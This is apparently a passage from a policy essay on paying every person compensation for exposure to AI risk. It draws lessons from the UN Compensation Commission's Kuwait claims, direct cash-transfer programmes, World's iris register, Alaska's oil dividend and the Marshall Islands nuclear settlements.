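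Developing countries at COP31 wanted to tell the board to create a permanent procedure for rapid payments. The European Union called this micromanaging, and the chairs removed the explicit reference. Hong (2026) reports in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* that the poorest countries also wanted the text to call on developed countries to contribute more. The final text dropped even a milder sentence about the importance of adequate resources.

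A fund that paid people for exposure to AI risk could avoid some of this delay because it would pay them before any disaster. It would still need the money on hand, and $822 million divided among the world's eight billion people is about ten cents each.

### The dispute over direct access

Governments and community groups both ask for direct access to the Fund. Governments mean that money should go to their treasuries without passing through a UN agency or a development bank, while community groups mean that it should go to villages without passing through the government.

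Activists wanted the start-up phase to support action by communities, but the board favoured national responses, according to e-mc2.gr's *Loss and damage fund to hand out $250 million in initial phase*. The Fund's secretariat accepts much of the activists' argument, saying in its proposal that people dealing with the damage are often best placed to judge what they need. A farmer knows which footbridge the flood destroyed and which one her children use to get to school, but an official in the capital may not.

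Indigenous peoples have a further reason to want their own route, because some are in conflict with their governments. If the Ogiek wanted money from the Fund for drought damage to the Mau Forest, they would need the endorsement of the government that evicted them from it. Climate Funds Update criticises the Fund's rules for making no clear commitment to human rights. It says that in the start-up phase the Fund will deal with indigenous peoples' concerns mainly by checking that projects do them no harm, which is much less than letting them choose the projects.

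Governments reply that they are the ones who have to rebuild the roads and hospitals, often with borrowed money. A small grant cannot move a coastal town inland, and dozens of separate village projects may duplicate one another or leave gaps. An elected government can add that, unlike a foreign-funded charity, it answers to the people who lost their homes. Governments also resent foreign institutions deciding what their countries need. Eco-Business' *Concerns emerge over scaled down loss and damage fund* reports that Egypt, Timor-Leste and Brazil opposed relying only on development banks, the International Monetary Fund and UN agencies.

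Many board members from developing countries also suspected that developed countries stressed the needs of small islands and local communities to keep the whole fund small. They may have been right, given how little the developed countries had pledged. But that does not answer the villagers' complaint that distant officials in the capital decide what they need, which is much like those officials' own complaint about decisions made in Washington.

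Under the compromise, governments kept control of the applications and communities were promised consultation. The board's criteria favour projects that involve local people, but communities cannot veto a project. The governing rules still provide for small grants, though the secretariat proposed postponing them because the Fund was short of money and staff.

If a village of 300 people needs $20,000 to repair its school, the smallest start-up grant, $5 million, is 250 times too large. A ministry could apply for that amount and divide it among 250 such villages, but each village would then depend on the ministry. The secretariat suggested that budget support could include safeguards such as separate accounts, payment in instalments and independent evaluations. All of these would have helped Congo's war victims if somebody outside the ministry had enforced them.

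Other funds pay communities without passing the money through the national treasury. The Climate Investment Funds, which normally work through development banks, have a separate grant scheme for indigenous peoples and local communities. A non-profit body outside the state runs the scheme in each country. The Global Environment Facility makes grants of up to $50,000 to communities, mostly through the UN Development Programme. These schemes need a trustee that can check many small projects without spending most of the money on the checks.

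### Paying households directly

Scotland has paid some families directly for climate losses. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, it became the first government to pledge money specifically for loss and damage, and its first minister, Nicola Sturgeon, called the money reparation, not charity. After Cyclone Freddy flooded southern Malawi in March 2023 and left more than 1,000 people dead or missing, Scotland funded a programme there run by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash with no conditions attached. The programme gave about $750 to each of roughly 2,700 families, or about $2 million in all.

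The families decided how to use the money. Christopher Bingala, a farmer who had lost his house in the flood, used his payment to build another in a safer place. Advocates of cash payments hope for outcomes like his, but individual accounts do not show how the average family did, or how it would have done without the money.

Better evidence comes from Bangladesh, where the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households along the Jamuna river in July 2020, shortly before a forecast flood peaked. An evaluation led by the economist Ashley Pople compared them with similar households that the programme had not managed to pay. During the flood, the paid households were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating. The unpaid households may have been worse off to begin with, since some lacked a mobile money account, so the true effect could be smaller. The programme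 was closer to risk compensation than most climate aid, because it paid people at risk before anyone knew how much they would lose.

At $750 per family, the $20 million set aside for Nepal could pay nearly 27,000 families, before running costs. Nepal may do better to spend some of it on bridges or flood warnings, which no family can buy alone. But the Malawi programme shows that a foreign government can pay people for climate losses without sending the money through their country's treasury. That programme was small and covered a limited area where it was easy to see who the flood had harmed, so it leaves open whether anyone could do the same for a whole population.

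### How much reaches local people?

Estimates of the local share of climate finance are low, but they measure different things. The International Institute for Environment and Development, a research group in London, estimated in 2017 that climate funds had approved $17.4 billion between 2003 and 2016 and that less than 10% was for local projects. It counted money as local if the project was meant to support local activity, even if local people did not control the money.

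The Rainforest Foundation Norway looked at a narrower category, aid that supported indigenous peoples' and local communities' land rights and forest management between 2011 and 2020. This came to about $270 million a year, less than 1% of climate aid. Only about 17% of it went to projects with an indigenous organisation named as a participant.

Suppose a UN agency receives $10 million to dig wells in 50 villages, and gives the village councils $500,000 of it to spend as they choose. Under the first definition, all $10 million is local. If local money means money that villagers control, the local share is 5%. Neither figure measures theft, since the agency may have spent the other $9.5 million honestly on good wells. Low local shares are therefore evidence about who controls climate finance, but only weak evidence of leakage.

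### What the International Court of Justice decided

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly, in a request led by Vanuatu, asked the ICJ what states must do about climate change and what follows if they fail. It asked separately about the consequences for states, especially small island states, and for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations".

On 23 July 2025, the court held unanimously that a country which breaches its climate obligations commits a wrongful act and may owe full reparation, including compensation, to the states it has injured. An injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its loss. Showing this is hard when many countries have contributed to the same warming, but the court did not consider it impossible. Small island states have the same remedies as other injured states.

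The court also held that the climate treaties do not displace the ordinary rules on state responsibility. Under the Paris exclusion, therefore, nobody can use Article 8 to demand compensation, but an injured state may still have a claim under other law. Countries such as the Pacific states were sensible to take money from a voluntary fund while reserving their rights.

The court offered peoples and individuals much less. It accepted that climate change can interfere with human rights, and said that states have to protect the climate to respect those rights. But whether a person or a people can hold a state responsible depends on the treaty or other law they rely on. The opinion gives them no general claim to compensation. It is also only advisory, and the court did not decide whether any particular country had broken the law.

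Some treaties let people bring complaints themselves. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated the rights of indigenous Torres Strait Islanders by failing to protect their islands adequately from climate change, and said that it should compensate them. The Committee cannot enforce its findings, and the islanders were complaining about their own government. Six young people from Portugal tried to bring a case against Portugal and 32 other European countries, but the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that the other countries' human rights duties did not extend to people in Portugal.

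The girl in Azerbaijan would have a similar problem. She might be able to argue under a human rights treaty that her government had failed to protect her from dangerous AI, but her government did not build it. Against the United States, she would probably still depend on diplomatic protection by her own government. Under the ordinary rules on state responsibility, however, when a country breaches a duty owed to all states, as the court said some climate duties are, even a state that has suffered no injury can demand reparation for those the duty protects. If governments agreed on a duty of that kind for AI, another country could demand reparation for the girl when her own government refused to.

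## Can every person be paid directly?

Scotland's programme in Malawi gave money to about 2,700 families. A scheme that paid everyone for exposure to AI risk would have to reach more than eight billion people, which nobody has tried. The closest precedent is the UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 to compensate people, companies and governments for losses caused by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It paid about 1.5 million claims, using a share of Iraq's oil revenue.

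### How the commission handled 2.7 million claims

Iraq's invasion of Kuwait drove out more than a million people, most of them migrant workers who left behind savings, wages and belongings. In *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission*, Wooldridge and Elias (2003), two members of the commission's staff, explain that it would not have been feasible to examine each person's losses separately. The commission therefore sorted the claims into six categories and used quicker methods for the small claims.

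| Category | What it covered | Successful claims | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Having to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | $3.15 billion |
| B | Serious injury, or the death of a close relative | 3,935 | $13.4 million |
| C | Personal losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | $5.19 billion |
| D | Personal losses above $100,000 | 10,673 | $3.52 billion |
| E | Losses of companies | 3,703 | $26.4 billion |
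| F | Losses of governments and international organisations | 290 | $14.1 billion |

According to the final figures in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022), individuals made up 99.7% of the successful claimants but received less than a quarter of the $52.4 billion. Individuals did have priority, and companies and governments received nothing until each successful claimant in the first three categories had been allotted up to $2,500.

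A worker who had fled received a fixed $2,500, or $4,000 if he gave up the right to claim for anything else. He needed only simple evidence that he had left, and when. McGovern (2009), who helped design the checks on these claims, describes them in *Dispute System Design*. A computer compared the lists of claimants with separate records of who had entered and left the two countries. The number of foreigners living there on the day of the invasion also capped how many could have fled.

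The commissioners examined representative samples and applied what they learned to similar claims. For losses up to $100,000, they used statistical models to estimate what a claimant had probably lost. They checked claims within the expected range lightly and scrutinized higher ones more closely.

McGovern calls this "rough justice". Some people received a little more or less than they had lost, so that everyone could get a decision within a few years. Iraq had almost no chance to dispute the small claims. It had already accepted liability, and McGovern thinks its exclusion probably made no difference to the total it paid, although it may have changed individual awards.

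The commission decided the last ordinary claims for forced departure in 1996 and released the last of the money for them in September 2000, ten years after the invasion. Iraq caused part of the delay by refusing for years to sell oil on the UN's terms. The commission finished reviewing all claims in 2005, and Iraq paid its final instalment in January 2022. By then the commission had spent $426 million on running costs, or 0.81% of what it awarded.

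#### Governments as couriers

Individuals could not apply to the UN Compensation Commission themselves. Their governments handed out the forms, sent in the claims and received the money. Under the rules in the commission's *Distribution of Compensation Awards by Submitting Entities*, a government could keep up to 1.5% of the smaller awards and 3% of the larger ones, but only to cover what it had spent. It had six months to pay people and another three to report that it had done so. If it couldn't find someone within a year, it had to send that person's money back. The commission could suspend further payments to a government that broke these rules, and from 2003 it also required audit certificates.

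Some people had no government willing or able to file for them. Thirteen offices of three UN bodies, including the refugee agency, could file claims instead, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *The Claims*. By Gaffey's figures, awards through these offices came to about $54 million, less than 0.5% of what individuals received. The commission also paid $2,500 on each of 31,868 claims from bedouns, stateless people living in Kuwait, according to its *Summary of compensation by category of claim* (2024). Kuwait's government, which does not recognise them as citizens, submitted those claims.

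#### What went wrong

The commission's methods worked better than some of the governments that delivered its payments. *11 years after Gulf War, Filipino victims still fighting for benefits* (Pabico, 2001) found that by June 2001, months after the commission had finished releasing the money, the Philippines had fully paid only 21% of its 34,225 claimants for forced departure. Fixers, including some employees of the government's claims committee, took 20% to 50% of a payment for helping someone get it. That is at least $500 of a $2,500 payment, on which the official fee was capped at $37.50. One woman, Aniza Omar, lost her first instalment to an impostor with the same name and middle initial.

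The committee also kept interest on the undistributed money, and news reports accused an official of putting $683,000 of it in his own account. He denied this and said the account belonged to the committee, although only he could sign for it.

In Pakistan many victims never claimed. Dawn reported that most victims from tribal areas and southern Punjab had not heard of the scheme, which the state foundation in charge had publicised with a few newspaper advertisements. The foundation sent in another 28,000 claims in 2003, but the commission approved only 830 and rejected the others as bogus or duplicate.

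The commission caught 37,850 duplicate claims for forced departure before paying them. A later search found $82.9 million in duplicate and excessive awards. The commission could not recover $30.1 million of this, or 0.26% of what individuals received. The UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors on the implementation of its recommendations* (2005) criticises the commission for waiting until 2005 to search systematically, although it had recognised the danger in 1994. By then, many governments could no longer get the money back from people they had paid years earlier.

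The 0.26% figure understates the leakage because it leaves out whatever fixers took in Manila and false claims that nobody detected. UN investigators found that accounting firms in Kuwait had helped people file false claims for more than $100,000, and that the commission had no procedure for acting against them. The auditors wanted the commission to ask governments to describe their payment systems in every audit certificate, but it declined.

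### What would change for AI risk

Proof would be simpler than in 1991, when a claimant had to show that the invasion had made her leave, injured her or caused her a loss. If everyone faces roughly the same danger from AI, the girl in Azerbaijan would only have to show that she is alive. A scheme could pay the same sum for each year of exposure, without loss adjusters, statistical models or a category for business losses. Equal payments would still be only roughly fair, since a child would lose more years of life in a catastrophe than her grandfather would, but few people would want officials to put a price on the difference.

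The difficulty is the number of people, since eight billion is more than 5,000 times the number of claims the commission paid. The commission spent about $160 on running costs for every claim it received. That average includes complicated corporate claims, so a flat payment should cost much less to process. But a scheme that pays the girl $50 a year cannot spend even $20 on finding her each time.

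A scheme that paid every person directly would lack the known limit on the number of claimants that made the Kuwait claims easy to check. National censuses could provide such a limit. If Azerbaijan submitted 12 million names for a population of ten million, the payer would know to look more closely. But the Democratic Republic of the Congo last completed a census in 1984, so nobody knows its population to within several million.

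### Proving that someone is one person

The payer has to know that each recipient exists, is alive and has not already collected. The World Bank most recently estimated that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from its estimate of 850 million for 2021. Around half are children, and most live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia.

The other nine-tenths of humanity appear in some register, but almost no countries compare their registers, so a man with French and Lebanese passports could collect twice. Catching him would require governments to share data on everyone, which may be worse than paying him an extra $50. If 1% of people collected twice, the scheme would cost 1% more. Fake entries are a greater danger, because an official who controls a register could add a million of them.

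Fingerprints and iris scans make it harder to claim for invented people or to claim twice. India has enrolled more than 1.3 billion people in Aadhaar, a national register that uses both. Experiments by the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar suggest that the rules matter as much as the technology. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric cards made wage and pension payments faster and reduced theft. Officials there could still pay people who had no card. In Jharkhand, the state required a fingerprint check before people could collect subsidised food. The check alone did not reduce theft on average, and households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number lost about a tenth of the value of their rations.

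#### World and its critics

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project that aims to register every human being. OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded the company that develops it. To register, a person looks into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs her irises and converts their pattern into a code. If the code matches nobody else's, she receives a digital credential showing that she is a distinct person. She doesn't have to give her name. In many countries, people who registered have also received some cryptocurrency. About 17 million people had registered by late 2025, or 0.2% of the world's population. World's founders have suggested that such a register could one day be used to distribute a basic income paid for by AI.

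One objection is that a leak would permanently compromise people's privacy, since they can't replace their irises as they could a bank card. A government or company that acquired the register might use it to track people, and losing the credential would do more harm as more services required it. World replies that the Orb deletes its photographs by default, that separate institutions hold encrypted fragments of each code, and that people can prove they are unique without revealing who they are. If the system works as described, those safeguards would make a leak much less harmful, but most recipients couldn't check that themselves and would have to trust outside auditors.

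The safeguards do not resolve the objection about coercion. In 2023 Kenyans queued for hours to have World scan their eyes in return for tokens worth about $50, and the government suspended the project. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there. The court held that World had not properly assessed the risks to privacy and that consent induced by the tokens was not valid. Regulators in Spain, Brazil and several other countries have also restricted the project.

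Defenders can fairly say that governments require fingerprints for passports and pensions, and that adults are entitled to decide whether to accept a scan for $50. These arguments are weaker for compensation, because the girl would have to give up her biometric data to collect money she was already owed, while World was offering Kenyans something they had no prior right to. A scheme could offer scans as one option, but it should also accept documents, or testimony from neighbours and a local nurse, from people who refuse. It should also keep the payers from controlling the register. If World ran it, a body that Altman helped to found would decide whom his own AI company had to compensate.

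### Getting the money to people

The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that 79% of adults had an account with a bank or mobile-money provider in 2024. About 1.3 billion did not, but some 900 million of those owned a mobile phone. Phones are therefore the most promising way to reach people without accounts, and two programmes in Africa have tested this approach on a fairly large scale.

Togo's government launched the Novissi cash programme in April 2020 to support informal workers during the pandemic. People dialled a short code, which works on the simplest phones, and entered their voter card details. The system checked these against the electoral roll and sent mobile money within minutes. In just under a year it paid about 820,000 people, roughly a tenth of the population. Women received the equivalent of about $22 a month, slightly more than men.

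Novissi was fast because Togo had just updated its electoral roll. The program missed children, adults who had not registered to vote, and people without access to a phone. The roll let the system refuse a second claim on the same voter card, but a correct card number does not prove that the person typing it owns the card.

GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the Malawi programme, funded a later phase in which the government used phone records and satellite images to find the poorest people in rural areas. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing whole districts would have, but more than a full register of households would have. A payment for exposure would avoid that problem, since rich and poor people would both qualify.

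GiveDirectly's programmes, mostly in East Africa, enrol people in their villages and send money to their phones. Roughly 80 to 90 cents of each donated dollar reaches recipients, depending on the country. Much of the rest pays for staff to visit villages, check identities and follow up. Those costs are tolerable when a family receives $1,000, but a visit costs nearly as much when the payment is $20. An AI fund could save money by enrolling people once and paying them for many years, or by letting small sums build up before sending them.

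Paying people by phone can bypass government officials, but it does not eliminate theft. In 2023 GiveDirectly disclosed that some of its staff in eastern Congo had stolen about $900,000 meant for more than 1,700 families. Families relied on staff to help register their SIM cards, and the thieves kept control of the cards that received the money.

#### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Residents must apply each year and show that they lived in the state for all of the previous year and intend to stay. In 2025, a little over 600,000 people qualified for $1,000 each, out of a population of about 740,000. The rest include recent arrivals, people planning to leave, some prisoners, and people who did not apply. Running the scheme costs very roughly $10 million a year, or about $16 per recipient. Fraud typically involves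 claiming while living in another state, which investigators can check for in tax, school and driving records.

The campaign group Equal Right argues in *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All* that Alaska's dividend and the Marshall Islands' newer payments to all citizens have already proved that a worldwide dividend could work. These programs do show that a government can send everyone equal sums year after year. But Alaska is a rich American state with far fewer people than Lagos or Dhaka, and nearly all its adults have bank accounts and official papers, so its dividend offers little evidence about how to pay a herder in Chad.

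Alaska's dividend shows how such a payment can be cut when money runs short. Yelizarova points out that Alaskans do not own a share of the fund, so the state can reduce or pause the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for it, cutting each payment to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. If a legislature can halve compensation in a bad year, the payment is more like a benefit than a debt. For the girl to have a claim, the fund's rules must let her, or someone acting for her, enforce it.

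### Somewhere to complain

People also need a way to find out what the fund owes them and to object when it doesn't arrive. The UN Compensation Commission was weak on both counts because it dealt only with governments and its decisions on awards were final. Pabico describes a nurse who was injured when bombs hit her hospital. She learned the total due to her only because she had befriended an employee of the claims committee, a contact that thousands of other Filipinos lacked.

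A flat payment makes this easier, because the fund can announce one figure on the radio. A fixer will find it much harder to pretend that the sum was $30 when the whole village has heard that it was $50. The fund would still need a free telephone line in local languages, and local offices for people who cannot use one. The staff who take complaints should not be the staff who enrolled the callers. Complaints staff would have to deal with stolen SIM cards, misspelt names, and living people whom a register lists as dead.

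Even a good system would make many mistakes. If the fund wrongly refused one person in 1,000, eight million people would have grounds to complain. Giving each of them a full hearing would cost far more than the payments, so the fund should usually pay anyone with a plausible claim and investigate only repeated or organised fraud.

### People whom an ordinary payment would miss

#### Children

About 30% of the world's people are under 18, and few of them have accounts. Alaska pays a child's dividend to a parent or guardian. This helps families who need the money now, but gives the child little protection if the parent misspends it. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians holds children's shares in trust and, according to Yelizarova, often requires them to take a financial literacy course before they can collect. At $50 a year, a trust would hold about $900 for a child by the time she turned 18,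 before interest, unless the fees on thousands of tiny accounts used it up.

A scheme could divide a child's payment, spending half on her present needs and saving the rest. It should also allow late claims. Alaska lets young adults apply, until they turn 20, for dividends that their parents failed to claim for them.

#### Prisoners

Alaska withholds the dividend from people it imprisons for felonies and spends much of the money on prisons and services for victims of crime. That may be defensible for a share of oil wealth, but prisoners are exposed to AI risk like everyone else. A state that could keep prisoners' compensation would also have another reason to lock up its critics. In 2020 a federal court in California ruled that the US government could not refuse people pandemic relief payments just because they were in prison. Some prisons then took part of the money for fines and court debts.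 An AI fund could avoid this by holding a prisoner's payments until release, or by paying a relative the prisoner chooses.

#### Refugees

Refugees often have no valid papers, and host countries may not let them open accounts or register SIM cards. The UN refugee agency already gives many of them cash, which refugees in Jordan can withdraw from bank machines that scan their irises. But a register of refugees may endanger the people on it. Human Rights Watch reported in 2021 that the agency had collected biometric data from Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, and that Bangladesh had passed their details to Myanmar, the country they had fled. The agency said it had explained the purpose and asked for consent, but many refugees told Human Rights Watch that they had not understood. An AI fund could pay refugees through an agency they already deal with, but it should not give their names to any government.

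#### Women who do not control the account

The UN Compensation Commission set a single sum for a family that had fled, whatever its size. Paying compensation for AI risk by household would be a mistake, because each member has a separate claim and the head of the household would usually collect the money. Women are also less likely than men to have accounts (77% against 81% in the Findex survey), and many share a phone that belongs to a husband or brother.

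Paying a woman in her own name helps, but it may not be enough. In the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, women's wages from public works had typically gone into their husbands' accounts. Erica Field, Rohini Pande and colleagues found that women who received their wages in their own accounts, with basic training in using them, went on to do more paid work than women who only got an account. In Niger, an experiment led by Jenny Aker compared payments by phone with cash that women had to collect in person. Families paid by phone ate a more varied diet, partly because the women saved time and partly because they seem to have had more say over the money. A husband may still demand the PIN, so women should be able to collect the money in person, on a day they choose, without a text message announcing the payment.

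### Governments that tax, seize or forbid the payment

Even when compensation is paid directly to individuals, their governments can still take much of it. A government could tax the payments, as the US government taxes Alaska's dividend. An ordinary income tax would take little from poor people, who mostly earn too little to owe any. A special tax on the compensation, or an equal cut in welfare payments, would be harder to justify because either would transfer the money from recipients to the government. Developers could ask governments to rule out both in a treaty before payments began.

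A government can also take part of a payment less visibly, through the exchange rate. In 2021, researchers writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, calculated that Syria's central bank had kept about half of each dollar of UN aid it converted in 2020. The bank did this by making aid agencies use an official rate far below the market rate. If the same happened to a $50 payment, the register would show that a Syrian had received all of it, but she could buy only about $25 worth of goods. Paying in dollars would help where people can spend them legally.

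Some governments would forbid the payments. North Korea is unlikely to let foreign companies send money to its 26 million people, and recipients could go to prison if companies tried to pay them secretly. The payer's own government might also be an obstacle, because American sanctions would require developers to get permission before paying people in several countries.

The fund could hold the money for people it cannot reach. The UN Compensation Commission did so for claimants whom governments could not find, but it set a final deadline of 30 September 2006, and anyone who turned up later lost the award. A deadline was understandable for a body trying to close, but where a government blocks payment to its own people, a deadline would reward it for waiting. The fund should therefore keep these people's money until they or their heirs can safely collect it.

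## What did the Marshall Islands' payments for nuclear tests achieve?

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a group of Pacific atolls that it governed as a trustee for the United Nations. Nearly all the explosions were at two atolls, Bikini and Enewetak, whose people the US Navy had moved away. In 1954 the largest bomb, Bravo, spread fallout over the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. Islanders petitioned the UN that year to end the tests (UN Human Rights Council, 2022), but testing continued for another four years. Some Bikinians went home after President Johnson declared their atoll safe in 1968. Ten years later American officials moved them out again, because food grown on Bikini had exposed them to alarming levels of radiation.

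Marshall Islanders, like people exposed to AI risk, had no say in a technology that others were developing and that put them in danger. Money has since gone to their government, to atoll councils and to individuals, so the three routes can be compared within one country.

### The settlement of 1986

In 1981 and 1982 about 5,000 islanders sued the United States in American courts for between $450 million and $600 million. Their own government then settled their claims as part of the Compact of Free Association, a treaty that recognised the islands as a sovereign country, promised them American aid and let the United States keep military bases there.

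The *Section 177 Agreement* between the U.S. and Marshall Islands governments, which took effect with the Compact in 1986, was clearer about which claims it released than South Korea's settlement with Japan. The United States paid $150 million. In return, the agreement settled all claims "past, present and future" of the islands' government and citizens arising from the tests, and barred American courts from hearing them. If islanders sued anyway, their government had to cover the United States' losses, up to $150 million.

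American judges dismissed the lawsuits, largely because the settlement also created a tribunal to hear the islanders' claims. Voters had approved the Compact in a plebiscite, which gave the settlement some democratic authority. But the Compact also covered independence and aid, so a vote for it was not necessarily a vote for the settlement. The islands' government had also negotiated with the United States while the United States still administered the islands.

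The negotiators expected the $150 million to earn $18 million a year, or 12%. Those earnings would have covered $270 million in payments over 15 years, leaving the original sum unspent.

| Planned recipient | Amount over 15 years | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Councils of Bikini, Enewetak, Rongelap and Utrik | $183.75 million | 68% |
| Nuclear Claims Tribunal, for awards | $45.75 million | 17% |
| National government, for health care and radiation monitoring | $33 million | 12% |
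| Nuclear Claims Tribunal, for running costs | $7.5 million | 3% |

The fund earned only about $160 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Republic of the Marshall Islands Changed Circumstances Petition to Congress*. It lost 15% of its value in 1987. Because the payments were fixed, the fund covered the shortfall from its original sum, and by 2005 only about $4 million remained.

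Most of the national government's share paid for a health programme that received $2 million a year and came to serve nearly 13,500 people, or about $150 per person a year. The programme ran short of money because more people enrolled than expected and the sum did not rise with inflation. The US government worried that some of those enrolled were not eligible.

The agreement lets the islands' government ask Congress for more money if injuries emerge that nobody could reasonably have identified in 1986 and that make the settlement "manifestly inadequate". It does not oblige Congress to pay. The government asked in 2000, citing declassified records of wider fallout and stricter safety standards. The Bush administration rejected its case in 2004, but the UN Human Rights Council still described the request as pending in 2022. Developers settling AI claims might offer a similar clause, but it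 would be worth little unless someone other than the payer could decide when it applied.

### The Nuclear Claims Tribunal

The Tribunal's first chairman, the Australian lawyer Bruce Piggott, wanted to award fixed sums, spend the available money and finish within a few years. Members of the islands' parliament wanted a full hearing for each claimant and did not accept that the size of the fund should limit what people were owed. Piggott resigned in 1990.

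The compensation system that began in August 1991 was a compromise. Claimants had to show that they had lived anywhere in the Marshall Islands during the tests and had an illness on the Tribunal's list, which grew from 25 conditions to 35. The Tribunal then presumed that the tests had exposed them to radiation and caused the illness, and awarded a sum set for that illness. People with other illnesses could try to prove that the tests had caused them, with free help from an official called the Public Advocate. By 2003 about 20 had tried, and about half had won.

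This method inevitably paid people whom the tests had not harmed. The US National Cancer Institute estimated in 2004 that the tests would cause about 530 cancers among 14,000 exposed residents, who would have had about 5,600 cancers anyway. If the same proportions held for the illnesses on the list, the tests caused about one in 12 of the cancers the Tribunal compensated. The Bush administration thought the Tribunal had been too generous. But no doctor can tell which cancers the tests caused, so requiring proof would have left nearly all the real victims with nothing. The awards resembled risk compensation because they paid for the chance that the tests had caused an illness, but they went only to people who fell ill.

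By December 2004 the Tribunal had awarded more than $87 million to 1,917 people, an average of about $45,000, and had paid $71.7 million of it. It exceeded its budget for awards by spending some of the fund's original capital. It paid in instalments so that money would remain for people who had not yet fallen ill. This was fair to them but hard on elderly claimants, and more than 40% of the people granted awards by the end of 2001 died before receiving the full amount.

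Thornburgh, Reichardt and Stanley (2003), in *The Nuclear Claims Tribunal of the Republic of the Marshall Islands*, judged the Tribunal's procedures reasonable and its staff qualified. Although the islands' government had commissioned their review, they also reported that parliament had sometimes pressed the Tribunal, notably to make more people eligible. They thought this had only a modest effect on the total.

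#### Awards for the atolls

The Tribunal treated damage to land separately and heard a class action for each of the four atolls. Enewetak's case took almost ten years. The Tribunal awarded the people of Enewetak $385.9 million and the people of Bikini $563.3 million for the loss of their land, the cost of cleaning it up and the hardship of exile. Awards for property reached $2.3 billion in total, according to *Revisiting the Marshall Islands Nuclear Claims Tribunal* (Briscoe, 2025).

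Hardly any of that money has been paid. The Tribunal ran out of funds in mid-2009, when it still owed more than $23 million to individuals and $2.2 billion for property, according to BenarNews' *UN report highlights scars of US nuclear testing in Marshall Islands*. Individuals had therefore received about three-quarters of their awards. The atolls had received almost none of theirs, although they had received most of the fund's planned payments through their councils.

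The gap partly reflects how the Tribunal valued land. *Loss-of-Use Damages From U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (2005), a separate Congressional Research Service report, estimates the rent lost between 1982 and 1990 at $6.4 million. The Tribunal's figure was $64 million, based on rents that the islands' government had influenced. The United States was not a party to the proceedings. An official called the Defender of the Fund argued against the claimants, but his job was to protect a fund that was already too small to cover the awards.

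The award for Enewetak's exile is the closest example here to a flat payment for years of exposure. Its people lived on Ujelang, a remote atoll with too little food, from 1947 to 1980. The Tribunal allowed $4,500 per person for each of the worst 16 years and $3,000 for each of the other 17, so someone there throughout would be due $123,000. The Tribunal needed only population figures to calculate the total of $34 million, while working out lost rent and clean-up costs took years of expert reports.

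### Bikini's resettlement fund

Under the 1986 settlement, Bikini's council had to put just over half of its payments into a trust. The trustee could release capital only in an emergency, and then no more than 3% of it once every three years. The United States had also put about $110 million into a separate resettlement fund, which depended much more on supervision from Washington. The US Department of the Interior set the council's yearly allowance, although Grist's *The U.S. forced Bikini Islanders to deal with nuclear tests* reports that the department largely approved whatever the islanders wanted to buy.

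The fund was meant to let people return to Bikini. The mayor, Anderson Jibas, told the US Senate that experts had estimated in 2001 that restoring the atoll would cost about $361 million, more than three times what the fund had received. With no prospect of going home soon, Bikinians relied on the fund for their living expenses elsewhere. By 2017 its value had fallen from a peak of $129 million to about $59 million.

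That August the council asked the U.S. Department of the Interior to give up its veto. The mayor and 15 of the 18 council members signed the request, according to the department, which granted it in November. The council immediately withdrew $11 million. Senator Lisa Murkowski told a hearing that withdrawals had reached $15.7 million in the 2018 financial year, compared with $5 million to $10 million in an ordinary year, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported.

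Jibas argued that the old allowance barely fed people and left nothing to invest in projects that could earn an income. He called Murkowski's proposal to restore American control "colonialist and paternalistic", according to Courthouse News. He had some reason to, since the country that had made Bikini uninhabitable would again decide how much its people could spend. Murkowski replied that Congress had created the fund for rehabilitation and resettlement, which the new spending might make impossible.

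By February 2023 only $100,000 was left, and payments to Bikinians had stopped, according to People Daily's *US sanctions Marshall Islands and Palau officials over China ties*. The council had spent $4.8 million on 283 acres in Hawaii, which might have provided homes or income. But Honolulu Civil Beat's *Nuclear Descendants In Hawaii Are Incensed By Blown Bikini Atoll Reparation Funds* (2023) reports that the council never sent Washington the annual accounts it owed. It also reports that Bikinians protested because they could not find out where the rest had gone. Jibas allegedly spent some of the money on holidays and a pick-up truck, according to news reports.

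In February 2026 the US State Department barred him from entering the country, saying he had been involved in "theft, misuse, and abuse of funds", according to Reuters' *US bars Palau Senate president, former Marshall Islands mayor from entry*. This was a decision by officials, not a court verdict. Without accounts, the fall in the balance doesn't show how much anyone stole. At the old rate of withdrawal, the council would have spent between $26 million and $53 million over the same period, before any investment gains, so honest spending could explain much of the fall.

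Both arrangements served Bikinians badly. American officials let the fund fall by more than half from its peak, then handed over the rest without ensuring that anyone would check the spending. An independent trustee, chosen by Bikinians and required to publish accounts, would have addressed much of Jibas's complaint without leaving his council unsupervised.

### A payment to every resident

The two countries agreed to renew the Compact in 2023. Language about the nuclear tests helped end a deadlock in the talks, but the American negotiator insisted that the 1986 settlement remained in effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Formalizes Agreements With the Marshall Islands* (2023). The United States promised another $700 million for a trust fund between 2024 and 2027, and the fund was worth about $1.3 billion in mid-2025, according to *The Marshall Islands Just Quietly Implemented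 the First National Universal Basic Income* by Santens, who campaigns for basic income.

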